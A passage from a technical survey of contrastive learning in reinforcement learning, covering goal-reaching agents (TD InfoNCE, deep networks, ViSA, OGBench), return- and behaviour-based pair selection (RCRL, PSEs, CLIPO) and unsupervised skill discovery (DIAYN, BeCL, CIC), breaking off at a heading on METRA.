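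The case for the method depends on its experiments, which are fairly strong. Eysenbach and colleagues compared the contrastive agent with TD3, a standard actor-critic method, using hindsight relabelling, which trains an agent as if a state it reached had been its goal. On image-based tasks, they also tested versions of TD3 that added CURL's loss, DrQ's altered images or a reconstruction loss. The contrastive agent used none of these additions and beat every version on every task. CURL's loss added little to an agent that already trained on cropped images, so contrastive learning seems to contribute more here, as the value function, than it did in CURL, as an auxiliary loss.

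A model that directly predicts the distribution of future states did better than the contrastive agent in a maze for a simulated four-legged "ant" robot, where the goal was only a pair of coordinates. On a pushing task, the contrastive agent did better than that model once the goal had four or more dimensions.

### Learning from single steps

Drawing positives from whole trajectories is a Monte Carlo method: it waits to see where each trajectory went. It needs many trajectories to estimate the probability of a distant state, and it can learn about a route only if some trajectory followed that route from start to finish. Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, replace it with bootstrapping, in which the network's current estimate for the next state helps to train its estimate for this one. Their method is called TD InfoNCE, after temporal-difference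 learning. It rests on a recursion:

$$p^\pi(g \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(s'=g \mid s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[p^\pi(g \mid s',a')\big]$$

Either the goal comes up at the very next step, or the agent continues from the next state $s'$ with the policy's next action $a'$. The loss has two matching parts. One part, with weight $1-\gamma$, is ordinary InfoNCE with the next state as the positive. The other, with weight $\gamma$, needs examples of what follows $s'$ under the current policy, which a single recorded step does not contain. TD InfoNCE therefore draws random states $g_1,\dots,g_K$ from the data and lets each count as a positive to the degree that the network expects it to follow:

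$$w_i = \frac{e^{f(s',a',g_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(s',a',g_j)}}$$

The weight estimates the density ratio, and the division cancels the extra term that interfered with the ranking of actions. A state that is four times as likely as usual to follow $(s',a')$ gets a weight of about 4. Gradients do not flow through the weights. Since $a'$ is sampled from the policy being evaluated, data from an old policy can train the score for a new one.

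Bootstrapping also joins pieces of different trajectories. Suppose one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C. Monte Carlo sampling never makes C a positive for an anchor at A. With TD InfoNCE, the second trajectory raises the score for C at B. The weights then make C a positive for the step just before B, and repeated updates carry the effect back to A. Zheng and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with Z-shaped trajectories, using start and goal squares that never occurred together in one trajectory. TD InfoNCE found C-shaped routes between them, and the Monte Carlo version failed. In a second test, 95% of the trajectories took a long path to the goal and 5% took a short one. After training, TD InfoNCE took the short path, while the Monte Carlo version took the long one.

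The paper's abstract also reports a 1,500-fold gain in sample efficiency, but this is for estimating probabilities, not for control. The experiment used data collected by a random policy in a 5-by-5 gridworld with 125 states, where the authors could compute the true discounted probabilities. TD InfoNCE needed 6,500 recorded steps to reach the accuracy that the Monte Carlo version reached with 10 million. The gain was almost 20-fold over the successor representation, an older bootstrapping method that keeps a table of future-state probabilities. TD InfoNCE matched the table's 10-million-step accuracy with 520,000 steps.

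The gains are far smaller on robots. Zheng and colleagues report a median success rate twice that of the strongest competitor on the harder simulated arm tasks. On recorded data from ant mazes, TD InfoNCE raised the score from 72.6 to 86.8 in one medium-maze task. In the two large-maze tasks it scored 47.0 and 55.6, about the same as the Monte Carlo version's 48.6 and 54.1. TD InfoNCE is also more complex and has more settings to tune.

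### Deeper networks

Wang and colleagues kept the Monte Carlo method with InfoNCE but used networks with many more layers than the four or so in earlier work on these tasks. They put a shortcut connection around every block of four layers and deepened the policy and both encoders together. The agents learned from their own exploration, without demonstrations. The table shows how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spent near its goal, for six of the ten tasks.

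| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy push | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

The largest relative gains are over baselines of almost zero, so the absolute numbers are more informative. In the big maze, the humanoid with a 64-layer network spends only 6% of its time near the goal. Performance also tends to jump at a certain depth. For example, the humanoid falls towards its goal with four layers and walks upright with 16.

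Wang and colleagues used 1,024 layers only in the humanoid mazes, where performance in the U-shaped maze kept improving. Policy training became unstable at that depth, so they kept the policy at 512 layers. A run in the U-shaped maze took 3 hours with 4 layers, 17 with 64 and 134 with 1,024. SAC and TD3 did not improve beyond four layers. The deep contrastive agent beat all the other methods on eight of the ten tasks, but SAC was competitive in two humanoid mazes.

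Depth helps an agent both explore better and learn more from the same data. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by letting one network collect all the experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. A deep network therefore cannot make up for data that miss most of the environment. This may be why depth mostly failed on fixed datasets, where going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance on two of three and helped slightly on the third. Someone training from a fixed dataset should start with a shallow network.

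### Goals the agent rarely reaches

States that the agent rarely visits are rarely used as positives, so the network has little data on which actions lead to them. Raising $\gamma$ to draw positives from further ahead did not help in *ViSA* (Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues, 2026), on a task where a robot hand turns a valve at constant speed. Results were more erratic and slightly worse with values of 0.999 and 0.9999 than with 0.99, probably because all delays become almost equally likely and the score no longer separates near states from far ones.

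ViSA (Visited-State Augmentation) leaves the delays alone and gives each visited state $v$ a companion $u$ from later in the same trajectory, usually from near the end of the episode. Treating these companions as ordinary positives would make distant states look too easy to reach. ViSA instead uses an identity for mutual information, where $x$ is the anchor:

$$I(x;v) = I(x;\,v,u) - I(x;\,u \mid v)$$

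The left side is the usual objective. Estimating the right side lets the companions shape the encoder without changing what it should learn. (By the same identity, the last term is $I(x;v,u) - I(x;v)$. The paper prints its estimator with these two the other way round, so anyone implementing ViSA should check the sign.)

On six simulated tasks, ViSA generally matched or beat contrastive learning without companions. It helped most on the harder variants, such as pushing a box along the shortest path. On a real three-fingered hand that had to turn a valve to arbitrary angles, ViSA succeeded about 60% of the time after pretraining in simulation, roughly 1.5 times the rate of the earlier method. But when Nakamura and colleagues took companions from unrelated trajectories, or used them without the correction, the agent did worse than with no companions.

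This evidence is suggestive but limited. The simulations had three runs per task, and the success rates are averaged over all goals, so they do not show how much success on rare goals improved. ViSA also draws its companions from states the agent has already visited, so it can help with rare goals but not with goals outside the data.

### Longer routes than any in the data

An agent may also know the start and the goal without ever having travelled from one to the other. Wang and colleagues trained an ant in a U-shaped maze on pairs of starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on longer routes. With a 4-layer network, the ant reached only the easiest goal, 4 units away, but with 64 layers it sometimes reached the hardest, which required a route of about 6 units. This is a small example of what Myers and colleagues call horizon generalisation, and it shows that a network can join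 short routes to some extent even without bootstrapping.

Larger mazes are much less forgiving. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, compared six methods for learning to reach goals from fixed datasets. In one type of dataset, an agent wanders through the maze from one random goal to the next. In the other, each trajectory covers at most four cells of the maze, and the agent must join up to eight of them to complete a test route. These are the success rates of the Monte Carlo contrastive method with an ant:

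| Maze | Long trajectories | Short trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 95% | 53% |
| Large | 83% | 11% |
| Giant | 16% | 0% |

When Park and colleagues replaced the ant with a simple moving point, the contrastive method still scored 0% on short trajectories in all three mazes, so walking is not the main obstacle. Quasimetric RL, which learns a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, scored 80%, 84% and 50%. Under this inequality, going from A to C takes no longer than going from A to B and then from B to C, so the way routes join is built into the distance function. With the ant, this advantage mostly vanished, and quasimetric RL scored 18% in the large maze. HIQL, which bootstraps its values and sets subgoals, reached 67% in that maze but only 2% in the giant one.

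Park and colleagues did not include TD InfoNCE, so it is unclear whether it would close the gap. It was tested on the older ant mazes, but they note that those mazes do not require joining trajectories. There is good evidence from gridworlds that TD InfoNCE can join trajectories, but this has not been tested in the harder mazes.

The contrastive method has one surprising strength in the benchmark. With camera images and long trajectories, it reached 47% in the giant maze, while HIQL reached 6%. This makes it a serious candidate for a robot that uses a camera and has long recordings.

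Contrastive learning can also help a larger system follow longer routes. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (Daval, Peri and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to match a state and nearby subgoal with the sequence of actions that connects them, so that walking forward is represented similarly everywhere in a maze. After training in 4 of 20 identical rooms, HIQL with this encoder succeeded in 12 of the other 16, compared with 8 for HIQL alone. The encoder also improved HIQL by at least 10% in OGBench's giant mazes, though this result used the long trajectories.

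### Why a loose estimate can still choose well

To pick an action, the agent needs only the right order of scores for one goal, not the average used to estimate mutual information. If both scores at the fork were halved, to 0.59 and 0.33, the estimate would be lower, but the robot would still go left. A goal that supplies one positive in 10,000 hardly affects the average loss, so a network can have an excellent loss and still send the agent the wrong way whenever it pursues that goal.

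The number of candidates also limits the mutual-information estimate more than it limits the score. With 256 candidates the estimate cannot exceed $\log 256$, about 5.5 nats, but the ideal score is the same log density ratio for any number of candidates. Suppose the 255 negatives all have a density ratio of 1. A positive with a ratio of 1,000 then gets a probability of 0.80, and one with a ratio of 2,000 gets 0.89. That difference is large enough to learn from, even though both log ratios are above 5.5. At ratios of one and two million, both probabilities exceed 0.999 and the loss is nearly the same for both. Too few candidates can therefore harm control, but only when the choice is between actions that both make the goal enormously more likely than chance.

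The experiments support this. In Wang and colleagues' tests, larger batches, which supply more candidates, made little difference with four layers and helped only as the networks grew deeper, so the cap on the estimate was evidently not what limited the small networks. In Park and colleagues' large maze, switching from long to short trajectories cut the same method's success rate from 83% to 11%, and a tighter bound would not have supplied the missing positives.

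TD InfoNCE is more sensitive to the number of candidates, $K$, because it trains on its own estimates. Its weights cannot exceed $K$, so with 256 candidates, a state that is 1,000 times as likely as usual gets a weight of at most 256. Bootstrapping can pass that error back to earlier states.

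## Choosing pairs by reward, return or similar behaviour

Choosing pairs by crops or time gaps ignores reward, so it can fill the representation with detail that never affects the score. Another way is to choose pairs using the agent's rewards. If two situations lead to the same return, the differences between them probably don't matter for the task, and the encoder can treat the two situations alike.

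This rule can fail badly when applied to states. Suppose a robot in a corridor earns a reward of 1 when it reaches its charging dock, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In state A the dock is three steps to the left, and in state B it is three steps to the right. The table gives the return if the robot takes the first step shown and then heads straight for the dock.

| State | First step left | First step right |
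|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The best return is 0.81 in both states, so an encoder that groups states by return would give A and B the same vector. A policy that receives only this vector must act the same way in both, and if it always goes left, a robot starting in B never arrives. Giving two states the same representation is called aliasing. It does no harm if the states have the same best actions and the same action values, but A and B differ in both.

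### Grouping states and actions by return

Grouping state-action pairs avoids this problem, because going left from A and going left from B have different returns. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. The theory behind their method, RCRL, is based on a simpler procedure called Z-learning.

Z-learning draws two state-action pairs at random, follows a fixed policy $\pi$ from each, and records the two returns. It divides the range of possible returns into equal bins and labels the example 0 if both returns fall in the same bin and 1 otherwise. The encoder gives each state-action pair one of $N$ codes, and a table predicts the label from the two codes. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction. This loss is contrastive, but unlike InfoNCE, it scores each example separately.

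The labels come from single returns, yet they reveal whole distributions. The best possible prediction for two state-action pairs $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the probability that their returns fall in different bins:

$$f^*(x_1,x_2) = 1 - \sum_b p_b(x_1)\,p_b(x_2)$$

where $p_b(x)$ is the probability that the return from $x$ falls in bin $b$. Imagine a safe action that always returns 5 and a gamble that returns 0 or 10 with equal chance. Two safe returns always match, a safe return never matches a gamble, and two gambles match half the time. The safe action and the gamble therefore need different codes, although both have an action value of 5. In general, Z-learning aims to merge state-action pairs only when their returns have the same distribution over the bins. Liu and colleagues call such a grouping $Z^\pi$-irrelevance, and they prove that it determines the action value under $\pi$ to within the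 width of one bin.

They also prove that with unlimited data, any two state-action pairs that share a code have the same return distribution. With $n$ examples, the remaining mismatch shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This guarantee is an average over the data, so a rare state can still get the wrong code. The bound is very loose. With ten codes and a million examples, it is about 0.67 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1, even before adding a term for the variety of encoders the network could learn. The data must also include every action in every state. If the robot only went left from A and right from B, nothing in the loss would separate the two states.

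Two randomly chosen state-action pairs seldom have the same return, so RCRL departs from Z-learning by cutting each trajectory into segments. In Atari games, a new segment starts after every non-zero reward. In control tasks, a new one starts once the reward within the current segment exceeds 1.0. RCRL draws the positive from the anchor's segment and the single negative from anywhere in the replay buffer.

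This means RCRL partly chooses pairs by time, because the positive always comes from the same stretch of play. The returns within an Atari segment are also equal only without discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 50 steps away is worth 0.61 of an immediate one. The theorem covers none of these changes. Liu and colleagues did not test positives from segments of similar length cut without regard to reward, so it is unclear how much the rewards contribute.

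On 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps in each, RCRL reached a median of 18.5% of human performance. The same agent without the extra loss reached 16.7%, and CURL reached 17.5%. RCRL beat its base agent in 21 games but beat CURL in only 12, so its lead over CURL depends on using the median. Combining the RCRL and CURL losses gave 19.6%, which suggests that the encoder learns somewhat different things from each. Liu and colleagues also trained for 1.5 million steps on five of the games, and RCRL stayed ahead of its base agent in four.

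RCRL also beat CURL and SAC on several control tasks, with less variation between runs. But the comparison did not include SAC with crops alone, which does about as well as CURL. All of these tests measure learning speed on the training task, so they don't show whether return-based pairs help an agent generalise.

### Grouping states by what the agent should do

The corridor example suggests a different rule, which is to match states that call for the same actions. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this rule into a distance between states, usually states from different environments:

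$$d^*(x,y) = D\big(\pi^*(x),\pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\, W_{d^*}\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot\mid x),\,P^{\pi^*}(\cdot\mid y)\big)$$

The first term measures how much the optimal actions differ now. With discrete actions, it is 0 if the optimal policies agree and 1 if they never choose the same action. The second term compares the distributions of next states using the Wasserstein distance $W$, which is the smallest average distance, measured by $d^*$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The definition of $d^*$ is recursive, but applying it repeatedly converges to a unique solution because $\gamma$ is below 1. If the environment has no randomness, the second term is $\gamma$ times the distance between the two next states.

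Agarwal and colleagues' main test is a game in which the agent runs to the right and must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right moment. If two levels have obstacles in different places, the states two steps before the jump in each level call for the same actions from then on, so their distance is 0. If one state is two steps before the jump and the other is three, the optimal actions differ on the third and fourth moves, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the distance is $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 \approx 1.54$.

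An older distance, called bisimulation, has the same form but compares rewards instead of actions. In the jumping game, it treats states as identical if they are equally far from the start, even when the obstacle is close in one and distant in the other. It can also place a state farther from its counterpart than from a different state. For example, two copies of a two-step task might differ only in their reward, which is 1 per step in one and 3 in the other. The first state of the lower-reward copy is then 3.8 away from the first state of the other copy but only 2.9 from that copy's second state.

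To build training pairs, the method takes a good trajectory from each of two training environments. Each state $y$ in one trajectory is an anchor, its positive $\tilde{x}$ is the closest state in the other trajectory, and the rest of that other trajectory supplies the negatives. A similarity $\Gamma(x,y) = e^{-d^*(x,y)/\beta}$ then weights the terms of the loss:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\Gamma(\tilde{x},y)\,e^{\lambda s(\tilde{x},y)}}{\Gamma(\tilde{x},y)\,e^{\lambda s(\tilde{x},y)} + \sum_{x'\neq\tilde{x}}\big(1-\Gamma(x',y)\big)\,e^{\lambda s(x',y)}}$$

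Here $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two representations, $\lambda$ sets how sensitive the loss is to it, and $\beta$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $\beta = 1$, a negative at distance 1.54 gets a weight of 0.79. A negative at distance 0 gets no weight, so the loss never pushes apart two states that require the same behaviour, as ordinary InfoNCE can. Agarwal and colleagues call the resulting representations policy similarity embeddings (PSEs).

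They also prove that if an agent copies the optimal action of the nearest known state, its total discounted disagreement with the optimal policy is at most $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance to that state. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this factor is 19, while the largest possible disagreement is 10, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.53. It guarantees optimal behaviour when the match is perfect, but it is uninformative for the one-step misalignment in the jumping game, where the distance is 1.54. Finding the nearest state also requires the optimal policy of the new environment, so the theorem is more useful as a reason for choosing pairs this way than as a prediction of how an encoder will perform.

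The jumping game has 286 levels, which differ in obstacle position and floor height. Agarwal and colleagues trained agents to imitate optimal play on 18 levels and tested them on the other 268. In the "wide" split, the training levels span the range of variation, while in the "narrow" split, many test levels lie outside the range covered in training. The table gives the percentage of test levels solved, averaged over 100 runs.

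| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| PSEs | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Altered images | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Altered images and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Altered images and PSEs | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

The altered images come from passing each frame through a random filter that changes its colours. Adding PSEs to this augmentation greatly improves results in all three splits. Without augmentation, PSEs don't improve results on the narrow split, and even with it, most of the levels the agent solves there are close to the training ones. Agarwal and colleagues tuned their settings on 54 levels from the wide split, so the 87% score on that split may be slightly too high.

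Another comparison on the wide split varied the distance and the loss independently. With the policy-based distance, the contrastive loss solved 87% of levels, while a loss that regresses the representations onto the exact distances solved 17.5%. With bisimulation, regression did better, solving 41.4% against 23.1% for the contrastive loss. This is probably because the contrastive loss enforces the given notion of similarity more strictly, which does more damage when that notion is wrong. If a contrastive encoder generalises badly, it therefore makes sense to check the pairs before changing the loss.

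Altering images can itself cause aliasing. In a version of the game where the agent must jump over red obstacles but strike green ones, the random filters removed the colour information and hurt generalisation to new red levels. PSEs did better there, with or without the filters, because the two colours require different actions.

The main practical drawback is that computing the distance requires good, though not perfect, policies for the training environments. PSEs worked almost as well when these policies chose the wrong one of two actions up to 40% of the time, although the agent itself still imitated optimal play. With completely random policies, PSEs made generalisation worse.

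In a robot test, Agarwal and colleagues computed the distance from policies that DrQ had already learned. The agents trained with two background videos and were then tested on 30 new ones. The fairest baseline is a DrQ agent that starts from the same learned policies, because it gets the same extra training. Over six tasks, that baseline averaged 679 and the agent with PSEs 739, with a gain on every task. This is good evidence of robustness to changes in appearance, though the gains are much less dramatic than in the jumping results.

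### Correct answers as positives

Recent work applies contrastive learning to language models that learn from verifiable rewards. The model samples a group of answers to a question, and a program scores each final answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely. A correct answer reached through faulty reasoning gets the same credit as one reached through sound reasoning. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in *CLIPO*, on the assumption that sound solutions resemble each other while errors vary.

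CLIPO averages the model's last hidden states over an answer and maps the average to a vector with a linear layer. Each correct answer is an anchor, and its positive is another correct answer drawn at random from the same group. All remaining answers, including correct ones, are negatives. The method applies only to groups with at least two correct answers and one wrong one.

InfoNCE trains the linear layer, and the loss of each correct answer also changes its reward:

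$$r' = r + \max(-0.2\,\mathcal{L},\,-0.5)$$

The contrastive term thus penalizes an answer less when it resembles its positive more than it resembles the rest of the group. A correct answer keeps a reward of at least 0.5, so a wrong one can never score higher. Suppose a group has two correct answers, with losses of 0.5 and 1.5, and two wrong ones. The rewards become 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0. GRPO alone would give each correct answer a credit of 1, but with CLIPO the credits are 1.23 and 0.74.

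For any given question, the mutual information between correct answers is zero, because the model samples answers independently and they remain independent when only the correct ones are kept. Cui and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe CLIPO's objective as maximising this mutual information. The loss can still fall well below $\log K$ because many of the negatives are wrong answers, which the encoder can learn to tell apart from correct ones. CLIPO is better understood as rewarding correct answers for resembling other correct answers, and it has to be judged by its results.

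Adding CLIPO to GRPO produced modest gains. Cui and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. CLIPO raised its accuracy from 87.8% to 88.0% on the ordinary test, and from 73.1% to 74.6% and from 50.8% to 54.2% on two harder variants. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder mathematics improved from 64.8% to 67.2% on mildly perturbed problems and from 37.9% to 39.0% on strongly perturbed ones.

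The benefit was less consistent with other training methods. CLIPO raised the overall average for all four methods tested, but it made two of them slightly worse on the strongly perturbed problems. With DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, the average gain on the GSM8K track was only 0.13 points. The main tables don't report the variation between training runs, so differences this small may be noise. Freezing the encoder's linear layer cut the average gain over GRPO from 1.13 points to 0.35, which suggests that learning the representation contributes to the gain.

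Rewarding similarity could also discourage unusual but correct solutions. *CoLVR* (2026), which uses a related contrastive reward for visual reasoning, warns that forcing hidden states to align with those of correct answers may suppress exploration. Training on verifiable rewards is known to reduce variety even without a contrastive term. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), it can raise the chance that one sampled answer is right while lowering the chance that at least one of several is. CLIPO's main measure is the accuracy of single answers, which would not reveal such a loss.

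*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) uses InfoNCE without comparing representations. Its method, ConSPO, scores each answer by the average log-probability the model gives its tokens. It contrasts each correct answer only with wrong ones, so it does not reward correct answers for being alike. ConSPO averaged 44.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for GRPO, but the paper does not compare it directly with CLIPO.

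### When rewards make good pairs

The case for using rewards is strongest in cluttered scenes. In *Gaze on the Prize*, Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025) look for images that have similar features but led to different returns, since whatever distinguishes them is likely to matter. For each anchor, the positive is a similar image with a higher return and the negative is one with a lower return. The loss trains a small attention module that selects which part of the image the agent uses. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block among distracting objects, the agent learned the task with this loss and failed without it. The clutter was also present in training, so the experiment shows better learning in clutter but doesn't test robustness to new clutter.

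All such methods need returns that vary, which is a serious weakness early in training. If a game has not yet given any reward, RCRL never cuts the trajectory, so any two moments in an episode can form a positive pair. The encoder can then do well just by recognising the episode. Z-learning would label all examples as matches, and giving every input the same code would be a perfect solution. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their loss can also collapse or become uninformative when rewards are sparse. Task encoders that rank trajectories by return within a task have the same weakness.

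CLIPO has the problem both early and late in training. If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, only about 4% of groups of 16 answers contain the two correct ones that CLIPO needs. At a success rate of 98%, about 72% of groups contain no wrong answer. In *Beyond Success and Failure*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate computer interfaces and discard groups whose outcomes are all alike. They also point out that a success label hides differences in quality, since an agent that fails on its last click gets the same label as one that goes wrong immediately. Their method therefore favours shorter successes and penalises a failed attempt less if it stayed longer on a successful path.

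A more lasting risk is that the reward changes after the encoder has learned what to ignore. In Mazoure and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man experiment, the ghosts were harmless until one of them turned deadly. Pairs chosen by return would do little to make an encoder track the ghosts while they were harmless. Pairs chosen by behaviour have the same limitation, since a new reward changes which actions are optimal. PSEs help when the appearance or layout changes and the right behaviour stays the same, but they are not designed to preserve information that is useful only for a future task.

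For a single task with frequent, varied rewards, return-based pairs are worth trying alongside pairs chosen by time, with actions included in the comparison. Adding them makes sense only once the returns in a typical batch differ. PSEs suit a designer who already has good policies for several versions of a task and wants one agent to handle further versions. If the encoder must serve rewards that nobody has specified yet, pairs chosen by time are safer.

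## Choosing pairs by skill

Pairs chosen by time can train an encoder before any reward exists, but they give the agent no reason to prefer one action over another, which skill learning does. At the start of an episode, the agent draws a random code $z$, for instance one of 16 labels, and follows a policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ that takes the code as an extra input. The codes have no meaning at first, but the agent earns a reward when an observer could tell from its states which code it is following, so different codes gradually come to produce different behaviours. A designer can later pick the code that suits a task, or train a second policy to choose among the codes. Goal-reaching is the special case in which the code is the goal.

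The usual objective is the mutual information between states and codes:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the code before seeing a state, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it. The distribution $p(z)$ from which codes are drawn fixes the first term, so the agent can lower only the second. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), the best-known early method, trains a classifier $q(z \mid s)$ to predict the code from the state and rewards the agent with $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$. With 16 equally likely codes, the reward is $\log 0.5 + \log 16 = 2.08$ nats in a state where the classifier gives the correct code a probability of 0.5, and 2.77 nats where it gives a probability of 1.

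An agent can easily reach that maximum. A robot that stands still in 16 slightly different poses gets the full 2.77 nats, and walking across the room would not increase that value. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) calls this a well-known limitation of mutual-information objectives. The log-K cap limits only the estimate, but here the true mutual information cannot exceed $\log 16$, so a tighter bound would not make the robot explore.

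### Two states from one skill

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, respond by comparing states with each other instead of with the code. Their method, BeCL, runs the policy twice for each of $m$ skills and takes one state from each trajectory. The two states from one skill form a positive pair, and the $2(m-1)$ states from the other skills are the negatives. The encoder $\phi$ outputs vectors of length 1, and the score for a pair is the inner product of its two vectors divided by a temperature $\kappa$. A lower temperature magnifies differences between scores, and BeCL uses $\kappa = 0.5$.

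InfoNCE trains the encoder, and the probability that the network gives to the positive becomes the agent's reward:

$$r(s^{(1)}) = \frac{e^{\phi(s^{(1)})^\top \phi(s^{(2)})/\kappa}}{\sum_{j} e^{\phi(s^{(1)})^\top \phi(s_j)/\kappa}}$$

The sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, which gives 31 candidates when there are 16 skills. If every state has the same vector, the reward is 1/31, or about 0.03. If each skill has its own vector at right angles to the others, the positive contributes $e^2 = 7.39$ and each negative contributes 1, so the reward rises to about 0.20. The reward therefore encourages the agent to behave consistently within a skill and differently between skills.

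Yang and colleagues argue that this objective also rewards the agent for covering more of the state space. They split the mutual information between the two states into two parts, on the assumption that both states carry the same information about the skill:

$$I(S^{(1)};S^{(2)}) = I(S;Z) + I(S^{(1)};S^{(2)} \mid Z)$$

The extra exploration is supposed to come from the last term. But if the two trajectories are independent runs of the same skill, and the states are drawn independently from them, then the first state gives no information about the second beyond what the skill gives, so the last term is zero and the ceiling is $\log 16$ again.

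The paper's guarantee that $\log K - \mathcal{L}$ stays below the mutual information can also fail, because the negatives never come from the anchor's own skill. Suppose one of two skills always ends in the left room and the other in the right. The mutual information between the anchor and its positive is then $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats. With one positive, two negatives and $\kappa = 0.5$, the loss can fall to 0.04, which gives an estimate of $\log 3 - 0.04 = 1.06$ nats.

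A second theorem shows that with many negatives, a lower loss is associated with higher entropy in the encoder's output. This is closer to what the loss does, since it pushes the vectors of different skills apart. But an encoder can place two nearly identical poses far apart, so the theorem does not guarantee that the robot will reach very different states, and the evidence for BeCL has to come from its experiments.

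In a simple two-dimensional maze with ten skills, DIAYN learned distinct skills that never reached the right-hand side. BeCL's skills spread into different areas and remained distinct. Lowering BeCL's temperature from 1 to 0.5 sent more skills across the maze, but at 0.1 and 0.01 some skills became hard to tell apart.

### Transitions paired with skill codes

*Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces CIC, a method that keeps the skill code in the comparison. The anchor is a code, the positive is a transition $(s,s')$ that the agent made while following it, and the negatives are transitions made under other codes in the batch. Each code is a vector of 64 continuous numbers rather than one of a few labels, so the codes can distinguish far more behaviours. One network encodes the code, another encodes the transition,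 and the score is the cosine similarity of the two encodings divided by a temperature.

The reward comes from somewhere else. CIC starts from the other way of writing mutual information, $H(\tau) - H(\tau \mid z)$, where $\tau$ is the transition. It estimates the first term from how far each transition's embedding $h$ lies from its $k$ nearest neighbours $h_j$ among transitions seen before:

$$r \propto \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \lVert h - h_j \rVert$$

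The agent therefore gets more reward for transitions unlike its earlier ones. Laskin and colleagues tried adding terms to the reward for how well a transition matched its code, but novelty alone worked best, with an average score of 0.80 on walking and four-legged robots, where 1 is expert performance. Adding the cosine similarity between the code and the transition lowered the average to 0.70. The agent maximises only one of the two terms in the mutual information, and the contrastive loss shapes the space in which the agent measures novelty.

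Laskin and colleagues tested this role with three runs on one task. The policy collapsed when they removed the contrastive loss, and also when they kept the loss but replaced the novelty reward with the contrastive one. The length of the code also affected the results, which were poor below ten numbers and best at 64.

They also found a flaw in earlier tests of skill learning. In one common version of a hopping task, the episode ends when the robot falls, which in effect penalizes falling. DIAYN seemed to do well there, but an agent given only a reward of 1 at every step did better. When episodes had a fixed length, both scored close to zero.

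The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) avoids this problem by using fixed-length episodes. An agent trains for two million steps without any task reward, then has 100,000 steps to adapt to each of 12 tasks. Laskin and colleagues reported a score 79% higher than that of the next best skill-learning method and 18% higher than that of the next best method of any kind. When Yang and colleagues compared BeCL with CIC, the two were practically tied, at 75.4% and 75.2% of expert performance. (These figures average the middle half of all runs, which reduces the effect of outliers.)

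The results differ clearly between robots despite the overall tie. The table shows Yang and colleagues' results averaged over the four tasks for each robot. APT rewards novelty much as CIC does but has no contrastive loss between transitions and codes.

| Robot | No pretraining | DIAYN | APT | CIC | BeCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 628 | 446 | 674 | 738 | 708 |
| Four-legged robot | 254 | 517 | 471 | 583 | 720 |
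| Robot arm | 100 | 18 | 147 | 154 | 135 |

BeCL scored highest on all four tasks with the four-legged robot, and CIC beat BeCL on the other eight tasks. BeCL was at a disadvantage because it adapted a randomly chosen skill, while CIC used its first 4,000 steps to search for a good one. CIC's lead over APT is small on the walker and the arm, so much of its success there comes from seeking novelty. APT's average for the four-legged robot may be unreliable, since the published table lists identical scores for two of the tasks. Agents pretrained with DIAYN did worse than agents with no pretraining on two of the three robots.

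A high score after adaptation does not mean that the codes stand for useful skills. In the maze, CIC covered the most ground, but the paths of its different skills overlapped so much that Yang and colleagues could not tell them apart. Laskin and colleagues warn that CIC's chaotic exploration would probably break a real robot. CIC is a reasonable choice when a simulated agent will adapt to one task at a time, but a weaker one when a second policy has to combine the skills, which requires each code to have a predictable effect.

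### METRA's case for distance

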